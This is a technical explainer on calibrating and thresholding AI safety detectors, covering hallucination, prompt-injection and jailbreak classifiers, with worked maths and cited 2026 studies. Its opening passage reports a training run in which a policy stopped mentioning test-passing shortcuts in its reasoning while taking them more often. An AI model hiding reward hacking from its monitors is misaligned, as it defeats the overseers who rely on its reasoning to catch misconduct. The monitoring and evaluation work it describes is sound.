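When training acts on a policy's written reasoning as well as its answers, the policy may stop mentioning shortcuts, such as passing a test without doing the task, while still taking them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates this effect from a small training run separate from any production model. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without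 mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If 26% is a fair estimate of the growth in shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Of these, the silent ones rose from 11 to 46 and the openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80, so the 61% drop in vocabulary greatly overstates the improvement.

In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning was the cause, and that whatever scored the answers had previously been able to read the reasoning too.

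A company should therefore keep at least one check out of the reward. If it trains the support assistant on the hallucination detector's score, the policy may learn to phrase unsupported claims in ways the detector misses. The detector would then flag fewer answers even if the answers had not improved, and the company would need people, or a detector not used in the training, to check whether they had.

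## Calibrating scores and setting thresholds

In the refund example, the hallucination detector gave an invented sentence a score of 0.92, and the software cut it because the score was above an arbitrary threshold of 0.5. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and on whether a score of 0.92 means a 92% chance that the sentence is invented.

A model ranks well if it tends to score bad cases above good ones, which AUROC measures. It is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases it scores at 0.7 turn out to be bad. Good decisions also require a well-chosen threshold, and a model can be excellent at ranking while its threshold is badly wrong.

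*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports how well Jev detects prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to take control of the model that reads it. The AUROC was 0.982, so Jev ranked injections above harmless texts almost perfectly. Yet at a threshold of 0.5, it caught only half of the injections and raised no false alarms. Most of the missed injections still scored higher than the harmless texts, so a lower threshold would have caught many of them.

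### Calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose a detector estimates the probability that each of ten answers contains an error. It gives five of them a probability of 0.9, and three of those contain an error. It gives the other five a probability of 0.2, and one contains an error.

The expected calibration error (ECE) groups cases with similar probabilities, takes the gap between the average probability and the observed frequency in each group, and weights the gaps by group size:

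$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\,\bar p_b - \bar y_b\,\right| = \tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.9-0.6| + \tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.2-0.2| = 0.15$$

The Brier score is the average squared distance between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2 = \frac{3(0.01) + 2(0.81) + 1(0.64) + 4(0.04)}{10} = 0.245$$

The table compares this detector with two others on the same ten answers.

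| Detector | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.245 |
| Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.4 for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.240 |

The third detector is perfectly calibrated, because four of the ten answers do contain an error, but its scores don't distinguish one answer from another. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence that a model is useful. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and failure to distinguish between answers, and here it is about the same for the overconfident detector and the useless one. ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped, and opposite errors within a group cancel out. A real check needs several hundred cases, since one more error among the first five answers would move that group's observed rate by 20 points.

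### Temperature scaling

Neural networks are often overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) showed that their calibration had worsened even as their accuracy improved, and recommended temperature scaling as the simplest remedy and often the most effective. The method divides the model's raw scores by one positive number *T* before the logistic or softmax function turns them into probabilities.

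For the ten answers, the steps are:

1. Recover the raw scores with ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A probability of 0.9 gives 2.20, and 0.2 gives −1.39.
2. Divide by a trial temperature. With *T* = 2, the scores are 1.10 and −0.69, and the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.33.
3. Compute the average cross-entropy on labelled cases that played no part in training, and repeat for other temperatures. The loss is 0.742 at *T* = 1, 0.636 at 2, 0.632 at 2.5 and 0.640 at 4.
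4. Keep the temperature with the lowest loss, here about 2.5, and use it for all new cases.

The probabilities are now 0.71 and 0.36. The first is closer to the observed 0.6, but the second, which was exactly right before, is now too high. ECE falls only slightly, from 0.15 to 0.14, while the Brier score improves to 0.219. A single temperature can only move all the probabilities towards the middle or all of them away from it. In a yes/no task it leaves 0.5 unchanged, so it cannot correct a model that predicts "yes" too often across the board. It also does not change the order of the cases, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that accuracy stays the same.

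More flexible calibration methods need more labels. One adds a constant to the raw score. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes another, which fits a separate temperature for each class. Isotonic regression can map the original probabilities to new ones with any step function that never decreases, so it could change 0.9 to 0.6 and leave 0.2 unchanged. In *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026), isotonic regression reduced Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.124 to 0.008.

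### Thresholds from costs

Suppose a false alarm costs the company $2 of staff time and a missed error costs $100. If the chance of an error is *p*, letting the answer through costs 100*p* on average and flagging it costs 2(1 − *p*). In general, flagging is at least as cheap when

$$p\,C_{\text{miss}} \ge (1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

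Here the threshold is 2/102, or about 2%. Letting through an answer with a 5% chance of an error costs $5 on average, while flagging it costs $1.90, so flagging is cheaper even though the answer is probably fine.

The formula works only with calibrated probabilities, and at a threshold of 2%, even a small error in the probability can change the decision. Rafe and Das found in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) that Jev returns probabilities in steps of 0.01 and never returned 0 in 2.4 million answers. A 2% threshold would therefore let through only the cases Jev scores at 0.01. If a miss cost 99 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold would be 1% and every case would be flagged. A company with uncalibrated scores can skip the formula, add up the cost of the mistakes at each possible threshold on a labelled sample, and choose the threshold with the lowest total.

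The system can also abstain and pass the case to a person or a stronger model. If a review costs $1 and always gives the right answer, the cheapest policy is to let through answers scored below 1%, flag those above 50% and review everything in between. If a review costs more than $1.96, one of the two automatic choices is always cheaper.

Abstention relies on the model being less confident when it is wrong. Deußer and colleagues found this generally true of Jev. When they kept only the most confident half of its answers, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 96.3% on the banking intents of Banking77 and from 58.5% to 73.3% on emotions with hashtag labels.

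However, the same cut-off can give different results on another task. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, accepted Jev's answers only at a probability of 0.90 or more. On 172 questions from Spanish medical examinations, this rule kept about three quarters of the answers, and 98.5% of those were correct. In Spanish, the 42 answers below the cut-off included 10 of Jev's 12 mistakes, and the stronger GPT-6 Sol correctly answered 11 of the 12 questions Jev got wrong. On 52 diagnostic cases, only 13 answers reached the cut-off, and 11 of them (84.6%) were correct. Across all 52 cases, Jev's average probability was 66%, but its accuracy was 50%.

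### When harmful cases are rare

Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and a safety classifier has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In a million exchanges, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 9% of its flags (95 of 1,095) are correct.

The classifier may still be worth using. If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the 95 catches prevent 4,750 units of harm and the false alarms cause 1,000. But customers would not accept a system that blocks a thousand harmless replies to stop 95 harmful ones if a second check that takes little compute could separate them, which is one reason for using a cascade. The classifier alone would need a false-positive rate below 0.01% for half of its flags to be correct.

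Probabilities calibrated on a balanced test set are also too high when harmful cases are rare. If half of the test cases were harmful, a probability of 0.99 meant odds of 99 to 1. In live traffic, the odds before scoring are 1 to 9,999 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score means odds of 99 to 9,999, or a probability of about 1%. This correction assumes that harmful cases look the same in live traffic as in the test set, and that harmless cases do too.

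Verifying a low false-positive rate takes many harmless examples. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* examples is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when *n* reaches about 3,000. If a classifier raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless examples, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its rate is below 0.1%. A good classifier will often fail this test by raising at least one false alarm. A larger sample can verify the same rate while allowing some false alarms.

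| Harmless examples | False alarms allowed | Chance that a classifier with a true rate of 0.05% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 44% |
| 30,000 | 20 | 92% |

The prompt-injection test had only 116 examples. Jev's accuracy and recall imply that 56 of them were harmless. Jev flagged none of those 56, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 5%.

### Jev on 37 datasets

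Deußer and colleagues tested Jev 1.13 on 37 public datasets, including one on prompt injection, using one fixed wording for each and no training examples. The 346,009 requests cost $9.15. For comparison, they sent the same requests to two open language models, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, and read the probability of each option.

Jev scored higher than Qwen on 27 of the 37 datasets, lower on nine and the same on one. The 95% confidence intervals did not overlap on 11 of the datasets where Jev led, but they overlapped on all nine where Qwen led. Jev scored higher than Gemma on all 37. It classified 96.5% of film reviews correctly, but only 57.9% when there were five levels of sentiment. Its accuracy at checking whether a source supports a claim, the task closest to hallucination detection, was 78.6% averaged over the two classes, and ranged from 59.8% to 90.6% between sources.

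Jev's scores on the examination benchmark MMLU may be inflated. It scored 94.3% in subjects that need calculation and 91.3% in the others, although TypeSafe lists arithmetic as a weakness. Both open models did worse in the calculation subjects than in the others, as did Jev on a Chinese examination benchmark. Moving the options to different letters did not change Jev's MMLU score, which rules out memorised answer positions. Deußer and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that Jev saw MMLU questions in training.

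Calibration depended on the type of question. The table gives the pooled ECE.

| Type of question | Jev | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between options | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
| One yes/no question | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| One yes/no question for each of many labels | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |

Jev's pooled figure for Choice questions depends heavily on three large datasets on which it did well. The unweighted average over datasets was 0.061, and where Jev was miscalibrated, it was nearly always overconfident. On single yes/no questions, its probabilities for "yes" were slightly too low, averaging 0.465 when 51.8% of the correct answers were "yes". With many labels, they were much too high, averaging 0.209 when only 4.1% of the correct answers were "yes". Jev answers each question separately, without the information that usually only one or two of the 28 emotions apply to a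 comment.

Moving the threshold can fix many of these errors. Deußer and colleagues chose new thresholds on 1,000 labelled examples per dataset and applied them to the test data. The table gives F1.

| Task | Jev at 0.5 | Jev, tuned | Qwen at 0.5 | Qwen, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair terms in online contracts (UNFAIR-ToS) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 28 emotions (GoEmotions) | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
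| Attempts to get round safety rules (ToxicChat) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Void clauses in German contracts (AGB-DE) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

On UNFAIR-ToS, Jev's average AUROC was 0.994, so nearly all of the problem was the threshold, and tuning it removed most of Qwen's lead. On AGB-DE the AUROC was only 0.784, and no threshold could fix the poor ranking. Qwen's result on ToxicChat got slightly worse after tuning, as can happen when a threshold overfits a small sample. Tuning for F1 also ignores the cost of each kind of mistake, so a company should choose its threshold using its own costs instead.

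Good calibration on single questions did not carry over to sequences of actions. In blackjack, where the best move follows from the visible cards, Jev chose it 90.0% of the time, and 99.9% of the time when it gave its choice a probability of at least 0.9. But in a game about crossing slippery ice, its average probability was 0.70 for correct moves and 0.69 for wrong ones. Jev completed 35.1% of simulated household tasks, compared with 54.5% for Qwen, and often repeated an action right after it had no effect.

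### Whether the probabilities fit together

The probability that a statement is true and the probability that it is false must add up to 1. Calibration tests usually include only one form of each question, so they don't check this. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Jev related questions about 160 texts, each with exactly one of three labels. The sum of Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between repeated requests would explain. For Qwen, the difference was 0.293 when they read its token probabilities and 0.122 when it wrote its probabilities out.

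Jev's errors were largest where its answers were uncertain, which is also where a threshold matters most. In 31 of 480 pairs, it gave both the statement and its negation a probability above 0.5. When it was asked about each of the three labels separately, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. Its yes/no and Choice probabilities for the same label also differed by 0.09. Li and colleagues therefore advise against mixing question formats in one rule. The study is small and used one wording for each form, so some of the differences may be ordinary sensitivity to wording.

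Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, tested whether Jev can report a probability that can be calculated from its input. For example, if a box holds 800 objects of one kind and 200 of another, the probability of drawing the first kind is 0.8. Over 365 such items, Jev's answers differed from the true probability by an average of 0.08 for yes/no questions, 0.11 for a ten-level scale and 0.24 for a Choice between "True" and "False". In the Choice format, Jev tended to give "True" a very high probability whenever the true probability was at least 0.5.

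The Choice format did best in Deußer and colleagues' tests and worst in this one. The likely reason is that their questions had definite answers, whereas here the right response is to report uncertainty. Porcedda suggests that Jev has a hidden third value, "uncertain", which the Choice format drops before scaling the other two up to 1. A curve based on this idea reduced the average miss from 0.24 to 0.12. However, the curve was fitted to the same dataset, and a good fit does not prove that the hidden value exists. (The paper's headline improvement, from 0.771 to 0.978, compares a single probability with an interval, which is easier to get right.)

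The correction can change a decision. In Porcedda's example, a wrong action carries a loss of 100 and passing the case on carries a loss of 45. At the raw probability of 0.632, acting as if the statement is true has the lowest expected loss, 36.8. At the corrected probability of 0.40, acting as if the statement is false has the lowest expected loss, 40. If the system assumes only that the probability is between 0.40 and 0.77 and minimizes the worst-case expected loss, it should pass the case on.

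### Why thresholds stop working

A detector can produce more false positives on new traffic than on the prompts used to set its threshold. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied detectors that use a language model's internal signals to find attempts to bypass its safety training. They set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 harmless prompts from a curated collection. On prompts from real users, one detector's false-positive rate was between 12% and 27%, depending on the language model. Chance error from using only 200 prompts could explain a rate of up to about 9%, but not these higher rates.

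Resetting that detector's thresholds on real prompts brought the rate back to between 3% and 5%, but on Llama 2 it also cut average recall over 12 types of attack from 97% to 57%. For one type, recall was 11% at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%, so a small shift in the threshold determined whether the detector missed most of those attacks or caught them all.

A threshold that produces no false positives during calibration can still produce them when the inputs change. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a filter based on text similarity flagged none of 192 harmless replies during calibration. With new request templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of another's.

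**New languages.** On a reading test where guessing gives 25%, Jev scored 97.2% in English and 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde. A safety classifier can learn to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger, a shortcut that *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) tries to remove through its training data. Labels in one under-represented language sometimes help with others. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), a classifier built on Gemma had an F1 of 0.91 both in the language that supplied the extra labels and in other under-represented languages. With Llama, F1 was 0.80 in the language that supplied the labels and 0.63 in the others.

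Detectors that read a model's activations rarely work well on a different model. One hallucination detector in *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) had an AUROC of about 0.94 on the model it was trained on and between 0.33 and 0.59 on others, and *CHORD* (2026) found three more that fell close to chance. Detectors do better when the model they were trained on processes the other model's text and they read its activations. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), this usually lowered AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04.

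A routine for the support assistant could look like this:

1. Store each threshold with the detector's version, the wording of its question, the assistant's model, the languages it covers and the sample that set it. A change to any of these calls for a new check before release.
2. Count flags every week, which needs no labels. If the threshold should flag 1% of harmless traffic and there are 20,000 exchanges, about 200 flags are normal, and chance explains anything from about 170 to 230. A count of 300 means that something has changed.
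3. Have people label a sample of the flags and of the cases just below the threshold. A random sample of everything else will contain almost no harmful cases, so the company also needs a stock of known ones, sorted by type and language.
4. If the false-positive rate has drifted, reset the threshold on recent harmless traffic. For a 1% rate, that is the 100th-highest score among 10,000 exchanges. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), this method met its criterion in all 16 configurations for each of two models, with average rates of 5.0% and 4.8% for a target of 5%.
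5. Measure recall again on the stock of known cases. In the same experiments it was only 13% and 7% after the reset, about as high as the detectors' ranking allowed at that rate. When recall is that low, the detector needs retraining or replacing.

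## Detecting hallucinations with trained classifiers

Before a company can set a threshold for a hallucination detector, it has to decide what counts as a hallucination. A statement can lack support in the passages in the prompt, or it can be false, and either can happen without the other. Suppose the support assistant writes these four sentences:

| Sentence | Supported by the help pages? | True? |
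|---|---|---|
| "You cancelled within 30 days, so you will receive a full refund." | Yes | Yes |
| "The money will arrive within five working days." | No | Yes, the bank takes four |
| "Request the refund on the Billing page." | Yes | No, the button moved last week |
| "We deduct a $10 fee." | No | No |

*Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) reports a case in which a model had to name a film festival's director of the year from a passage that identified her only as the "Barbie" director. The model correctly answered "Greta Gerwig", but the language model that supplied the labels marked the answer as hallucinated, presumably because the name is not in the passage.

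A detector that compares an answer with the passages can only find claims that the passages don't support. It should flag the sentence about five working days and pass the one about the Billing page. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) argues that this standard suits customer support, where a company wants answers based only on approved documents, but would be too strict for a general assistant. To find false statements, a detector needs a better source, such as the billing database, unless the error is visible in the text itself, such as a wrong multiplication.

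### Three designs

| | Claim-level classifier | Token-level classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The passages and one sentence | The question, passages and whole answer | The generating model's activations at each token |
| Label | Supported or unsupported, for each sentence | Sound or hallucinated, for each token | Sound or hallucinated, usually for each token |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, with extra weight on hallucinated tokens | The same |
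| Cost | One pass per sentence | One or two passes per answer | Often under 10% extra |
| Use during generation | After each sentence | Usually after the whole answer | At every token |
| What it can detect | Missing support | Missing support, or errors visible in the text | Whatever its labels recorded, if the activations reflect it |

A claim-level classifier is a cross-encoder that reads a source and a claim. For a three-sentence answer and 1,500 tokens of passages, it processes about 4,500 tokens because it reads the passages once for each sentence. This would cost $0.0002 at Jev's launch price. The system first has to split the answer into claims and replace words like "it" with what they refer to, because "It will arrive on Friday" is unclear without the previous sentence. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) tested this approach by adding increasing numbers of factual errors to answers.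 Scores should fall as errors increase, so a correlation near −1 is best. A system that used Gemma 3 12B to split the answers and a separate classifier to check the claims reached −0.82, while the smaller Gemma 3 4B, judging answers directly, reached −0.63.

A token-level classifier can point to "five working days" inside an otherwise sound sentence. Few tokens are hallucinated, so developers give those tokens more weight in the loss:

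$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[\,w\,y_i \ln s_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-s_i)\,\right]$$

*s* is the score of token *i*, *y* is 1 if the token is hallucinated, and *w* is the ratio of sound to hallucinated tokens. If 5% of tokens are hallucinated, *w* is 95/5, or 19. The weight keeps the classifier from labeling every token sound, but it inflates the scores. If a token's true probability of being hallucinated is *p*, its ideal score is *wp*/(*wp* + 1 − *p*), so when *w* is 19, a score of 0.5 means a probability of 5%. The company has to recalibrate the scores before it applies a threshold based on costs.

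### RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact

RAGTruth is a dataset of responses that several language models wrote from supplied sources, in which human annotators marked the hallucinated spans. The tasks are question answering, summarisation and data-to-text generation. The annotators distinguished contradictions of the source from added information with no basis in it, and obvious cases from subtle ones. The question-answering part has 5,934 responses, 900 of them for testing.

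LLM-AggreFact combines 11 human-labelled datasets of claims and source documents, including a claim-level version of RAGTruth. On each dataset, a checker's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims it accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. The overall score is the unweighted average over the 11 datasets, so RAGTruth counts for one eleventh of it despite supplying 56% of the 29,320 test claims.

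In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) give the leaderboard as of 15 November and add their own commercial system, which combines three models. The last row, an older result for a general language model, comes from *HalluGuard* (2025).

| System | Average | RAGTruth | News summaries (AggreFact-CNN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 87.8 | 76.5 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 90.5 | 67.6 |
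| Clef | 79.0 | 87.3 | 67.3 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 89.0 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.6 | 85.9 | 69.1 |

The two leaders are tied, since GauntletScore's 95% confidence interval runs from 78.5 to 80.5. GauntletScore ranks this high because of the news summaries. On the other ten datasets it averages 79.8, while nimble-v4-max, a decision model with 27 billion weights, averages 80.6. Jev 1.13 scored 78.7.

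Classifiers with these scores can still make many mistakes. Two of GauntletScore's three models are decision models. Used alone, each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. If 50 of the support assistant's 1,000 sentences were unsupported, a checker with those rates would catch about 34 of them and wrongly flag about 105 supported sentences, so only about one flag in four would be correct.

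### Marking the unsupported words

CORTEX, a method by Furumai and colleagues, tests whether the passages affected each word of an answer. It runs the finished answer through an open language model twice, once with the passages in the prompt and once without. For each answer token, it subtracts the final-layer vector without passages from the one with passages. Adding the refund rule should change the vector for "30" in a particular way, while the change for "five working days" should be weaker or less coherent.

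Some sound words also change little, because they build on facts earlier in the answer. In "You cancelled within 30 days, so you qualify", the word "qualify" depends on the passages mostly through "30 days". CORTEX therefore computes

$$c_i = \Delta h_i - \sum_{j<i} \alpha_{ij}\,\Delta h_j$$

where Δ*h* is a token's change and α*ᵢⱼ* measures how much attention token *i* pays to the earlier answer token *j*. A small classifier receives both Δ*h* and *c* and returns a score for each token.

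The table shows results on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, with Qwen3-8B as the open model. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall. A baseline that did no better than chance scored about 0.05. Smoothing adjusts each token's score using its neighbours' scores.

| Method | Before smoothing | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, a classifier on the vectors from one pass | 0.418 | 0.508 |
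| RAGLens, a classifier on selected features from one pass | 0.458 | 0.507 |
| CORTEX | 0.534 | 0.594 |

Comparing the two passes clearly helps to locate hallucinations, but it helps less in deciding whether an answer contains any. On that second task, CORTEX scored higher than RAGLens when the open model was Qwen (0.760 to 0.668), the same when it was Mistral, and lower when it was Llama (0.689 to 0.733). CORTEX works on answers from any model, including closed ones, but it needs the finished text.

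Token-level classifiers can also find errors in reasoning without a source text to check against. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) had four language models mark the wrong parts of GPT-4o-mini's solutions to mathematics problems. They combined the marks, giving more weight to models that agreed with reference labels, and trained Qwen3 models on the result. GPT-5 and o3 supplied the test labels. The table shows each detector's F1 on the tokens of flawed solutions and the share of tokens it left unflagged in flawless ones.

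| Detector | Flawed solutions, Math-500 | Flawed solutions, AIME 2025 | Flawless solutions, Math-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 9.9 | 6.5 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained | 63.6 | 64.3 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.6 | 68.9 | 98.7 |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | 55.1 | 56.2 | 99.8 |

The smallest trained model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was better at finding errors than a prompted model more than 50 times its size. Increasing the trained model's size to 8 billion parameters improved error detection only slightly, but it reduced the share of tokens wrongly flagged in error-free Math-500 solutions from 5.2% to 1.3%.

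The detector transferred poorly to programming. On two code benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter version had F1 scores of 49.4 and 41.3, which rose to 73.6 and 70.2 after Min and colleagues added code to the training data. Its mathematics score stayed the same. Adding training data helped much less when a different model generated the solutions. On Gemini 2.0 Flash's solutions to Math-500, F1 rose only from 41.4 to 42.5 after the training data included mathematics solutions by Gemini.

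### Probes on the generating model

Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, attach a small classifier to a middle layer of the model that writes the answer. The classifier adds 3.7 million weights and scores each token as the model generates it, so a system could stop generating mid-sentence. They train the classifier and the model together by adding the classifier's cross-entropy to the usual next-token loss, so the model learns internal vectors that make its own hallucinations easier to detect.

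The training data consist of questions about Wikipedia facts newer than the models' own training data. Half of the prompts contain the passage with the answer, and the other half contain only similar passages. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the hallucinated tokens. Joint training reduced the share of answers with a hallucination from 57.0% to 13.3% for the older Llama 2 7B, while ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers reduced it to 43.8%. For the newer Qwen3-4B, joint training reduced the share only from 5.6% to 3.6%.

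Ridder and colleagues also tested how well detectors transfer. The figures are token-level AUROC in percent, and an asterisk means the detector was trained on other examples from the same dataset.

| Detector | RAGTruth questions | Ridder's Wikipedia questions | HDM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, reads text | 95.6* | 61.0 | 69.0 |
| HDM-2-3B, reads text | 90.6* | 68.7 | 75.0* |
| HallucinationProbes, reads activations | 70.1 | 70.0 | 76.4 |
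| RAGognizer, reads activations | 90.3 | 93.3* | 77.0 |

LettuceDetect has the best score on RAGTruth but is close to chance on the Wikipedia questions. RAGognizer transfers well to RAGTruth but loses 16 points on HDM-Bench. A company that chose a detector by its RAGTruth score alone could get much worse results than it expected on support questions.

Fonseca and colleagues built a probe for mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks and a router picks a few for each token. The probe uses signals such as how evenly the router spreads its choices and how much the chosen networks disagree. They trained it on quiz questions about news from 2024 and 2025, and tested it on questions from early 2026 and on four other datasets.

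The decision-tree version ranked tokens best on Gemma 4 26B, but its threshold did not carry over to other datasets. On the newer quiz questions, its token-level AUROC was 0.81 and its F1 was 0.78. On SQuAD, a set of reading questions, it ranked tokens almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.80, but its scores shifted relative to the threshold and its F1 was 0.14. On the other three datasets, F1 was between 0.12 and 0.18.

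Fonseca and colleagues chose the threshold on the same examples that trained the classifier, where its scores are unusually clear-cut. This choice cannot be the whole explanation, because the threshold still worked on the newer quiz questions. A plain logistic regression on the same signals ranked tokens slightly worse, but its F1 stayed between 0.63 and 0.75 on all five datasets.

F1 is also a poor measure here. One baseline with an AUROC of only 0.55 had an average F1 of 0.68, close to the logistic regression's 0.69, probably because it flagged nearly every token and a large share of the tokens were labeled as hallucinated.

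Computing the extra signals also made generation 2.5 times slower on Gemma and three times slower on a smaller model. HaluNet, an earlier detector that uses token probabilities and ordinary internal vectors, added 8% to generation time on Gemma and had an answer-level AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the new detector.

### From tokens to answers

Suppose a detector falsely flags 0.5% of sound tokens, and the system rejects an answer if any token has a flag. If the errors are independent, the chance of rejecting a sound answer of 300 tokens is

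$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{300} = 0.78$$

To cut the rejection rate to 5%, the detector could falsely flag only 0.017% of tokens. In practice, false flags cluster, so fewer answers are rejected. If false flags always covered blocks of ten tokens, the answer would have 30 chances of a false flag instead of 300, and the rejection rate would be 14% even without a more accurate detector.

Many detectors flag an answer if any part of it is flagged, which favours recall. Comparing the answer's highest token score with a threshold applies the same rule. *InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) flagged an answer if any of its sentences looked hallucinated, and had 94% recall and 63% precision on GPT-4.1 mini's answers to financial questions.

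**Smoothing.** CORTEX assumes that neighbouring tokens usually share a label, and sets the probability that the label stays the same from one token to the next. It then computes each token's probability of being hallucinated over all possible sequences of labels. Take three tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, and a staying probability of 0.93. If the middle token is hallucinated, each neighbour contributes 0.1 × 0.93 + 0.9 × 0.07 = 0.156, and if it is sound, each contributes 0.844. The smoothed score is

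$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.156^2}{0.9 \times 0.156^2 + 0.1 \times 0.844^2} = 0.24$$

so the isolated peak falls below 0.5. If all three tokens score 0.9, the middle one rises to 0.996.

Smoothing can also erase real errors, such as a wrong refund amount, which may be only two tokens long. A staying probability of 0.93 corresponds to stretches of about 14 tokens, and the 0.993 that Furumai and colleagues used for token-level results corresponds to about 143. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) found that the median hallucinated span in RAGTruth has only six to eight tokens.

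A system can require several flagged tokens in a row before rejecting an answer. If each token independently has a 0.5% chance of being wrongly flagged, requiring two in a row reduces false rejections of a 300-token answer from 78% to about 0.7%, although clustered errors would make the real figure higher. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, flag an answer when the share of suspicious fragments exceeds a set threshold. This tolerates a few false alarms in a long answer, but a 10% threshold would also pass a 20-sentence reply with one invented fee.

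Averaging scores over a span can also hide the point where a hallucination begins. Snel and Oh found that the generating model's uncertainty at each token separated the first token of a hallucinated span from sound tokens with an AUROC near 0.8, but for later tokens the AUROC was barely above 0.5. Once the model has written "within five", for example, the words "working days" are easy to predict, so including them in the average weakens the signal. Detectors that compare the text with its source may suffer less from this.

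The most direct solution is to choose a threshold that the highest token score in an answer exceeds in only 1% of, say, 2,000 answers that people have confirmed as sound. This accounts for clustering without assuming anything about independence. Long answers have more chances of a high score, so they may need their own threshold.

### Whether activations show that a model knows it is wrong

Within a single dataset, probes on activations often distinguish hallucinated text from correct text well. Some researchers have concluded that a model knows internally when it is wrong, and Azaria and Mitchell titled their 2023 paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. The results have at least three simpler explanations.

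A probe trained to detect hallucinations may instead detect whether the prompt contained a passage of evidence. In the study by Fonseca and colleagues, 85% of Gemma's training answers were labeled hallucinated when the prompt contained no evidence, and 13% when it did. A rule that ignored the answer and flagged every case without evidence would match 86% of those labels. The same rule may also work on the test sets, because the paper's dataset table lists answers with and without evidence for all five, although its main text says three of them had no evidence.

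A probe may also be comparing the answer with the passages, as an ordinary text classifier does. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier on signals from Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, and applied it to GPT-4.1 mini's answers. Its F1 was 75%, the same as on Qwen's own answers, even though Qwen's signals cannot measure GPT-4.1 mini's stored knowledge. The RAGTruth results for CORTEX and RAGognizer also came from answers written by other models.

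Finally, the activations may reflect uncertainty. A model is often uncertain when it guesses, but it can state with full confidence an outdated refund rule that it learned in training. Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that detectors based on internal signals treat such errors as low-uncertainty cases.

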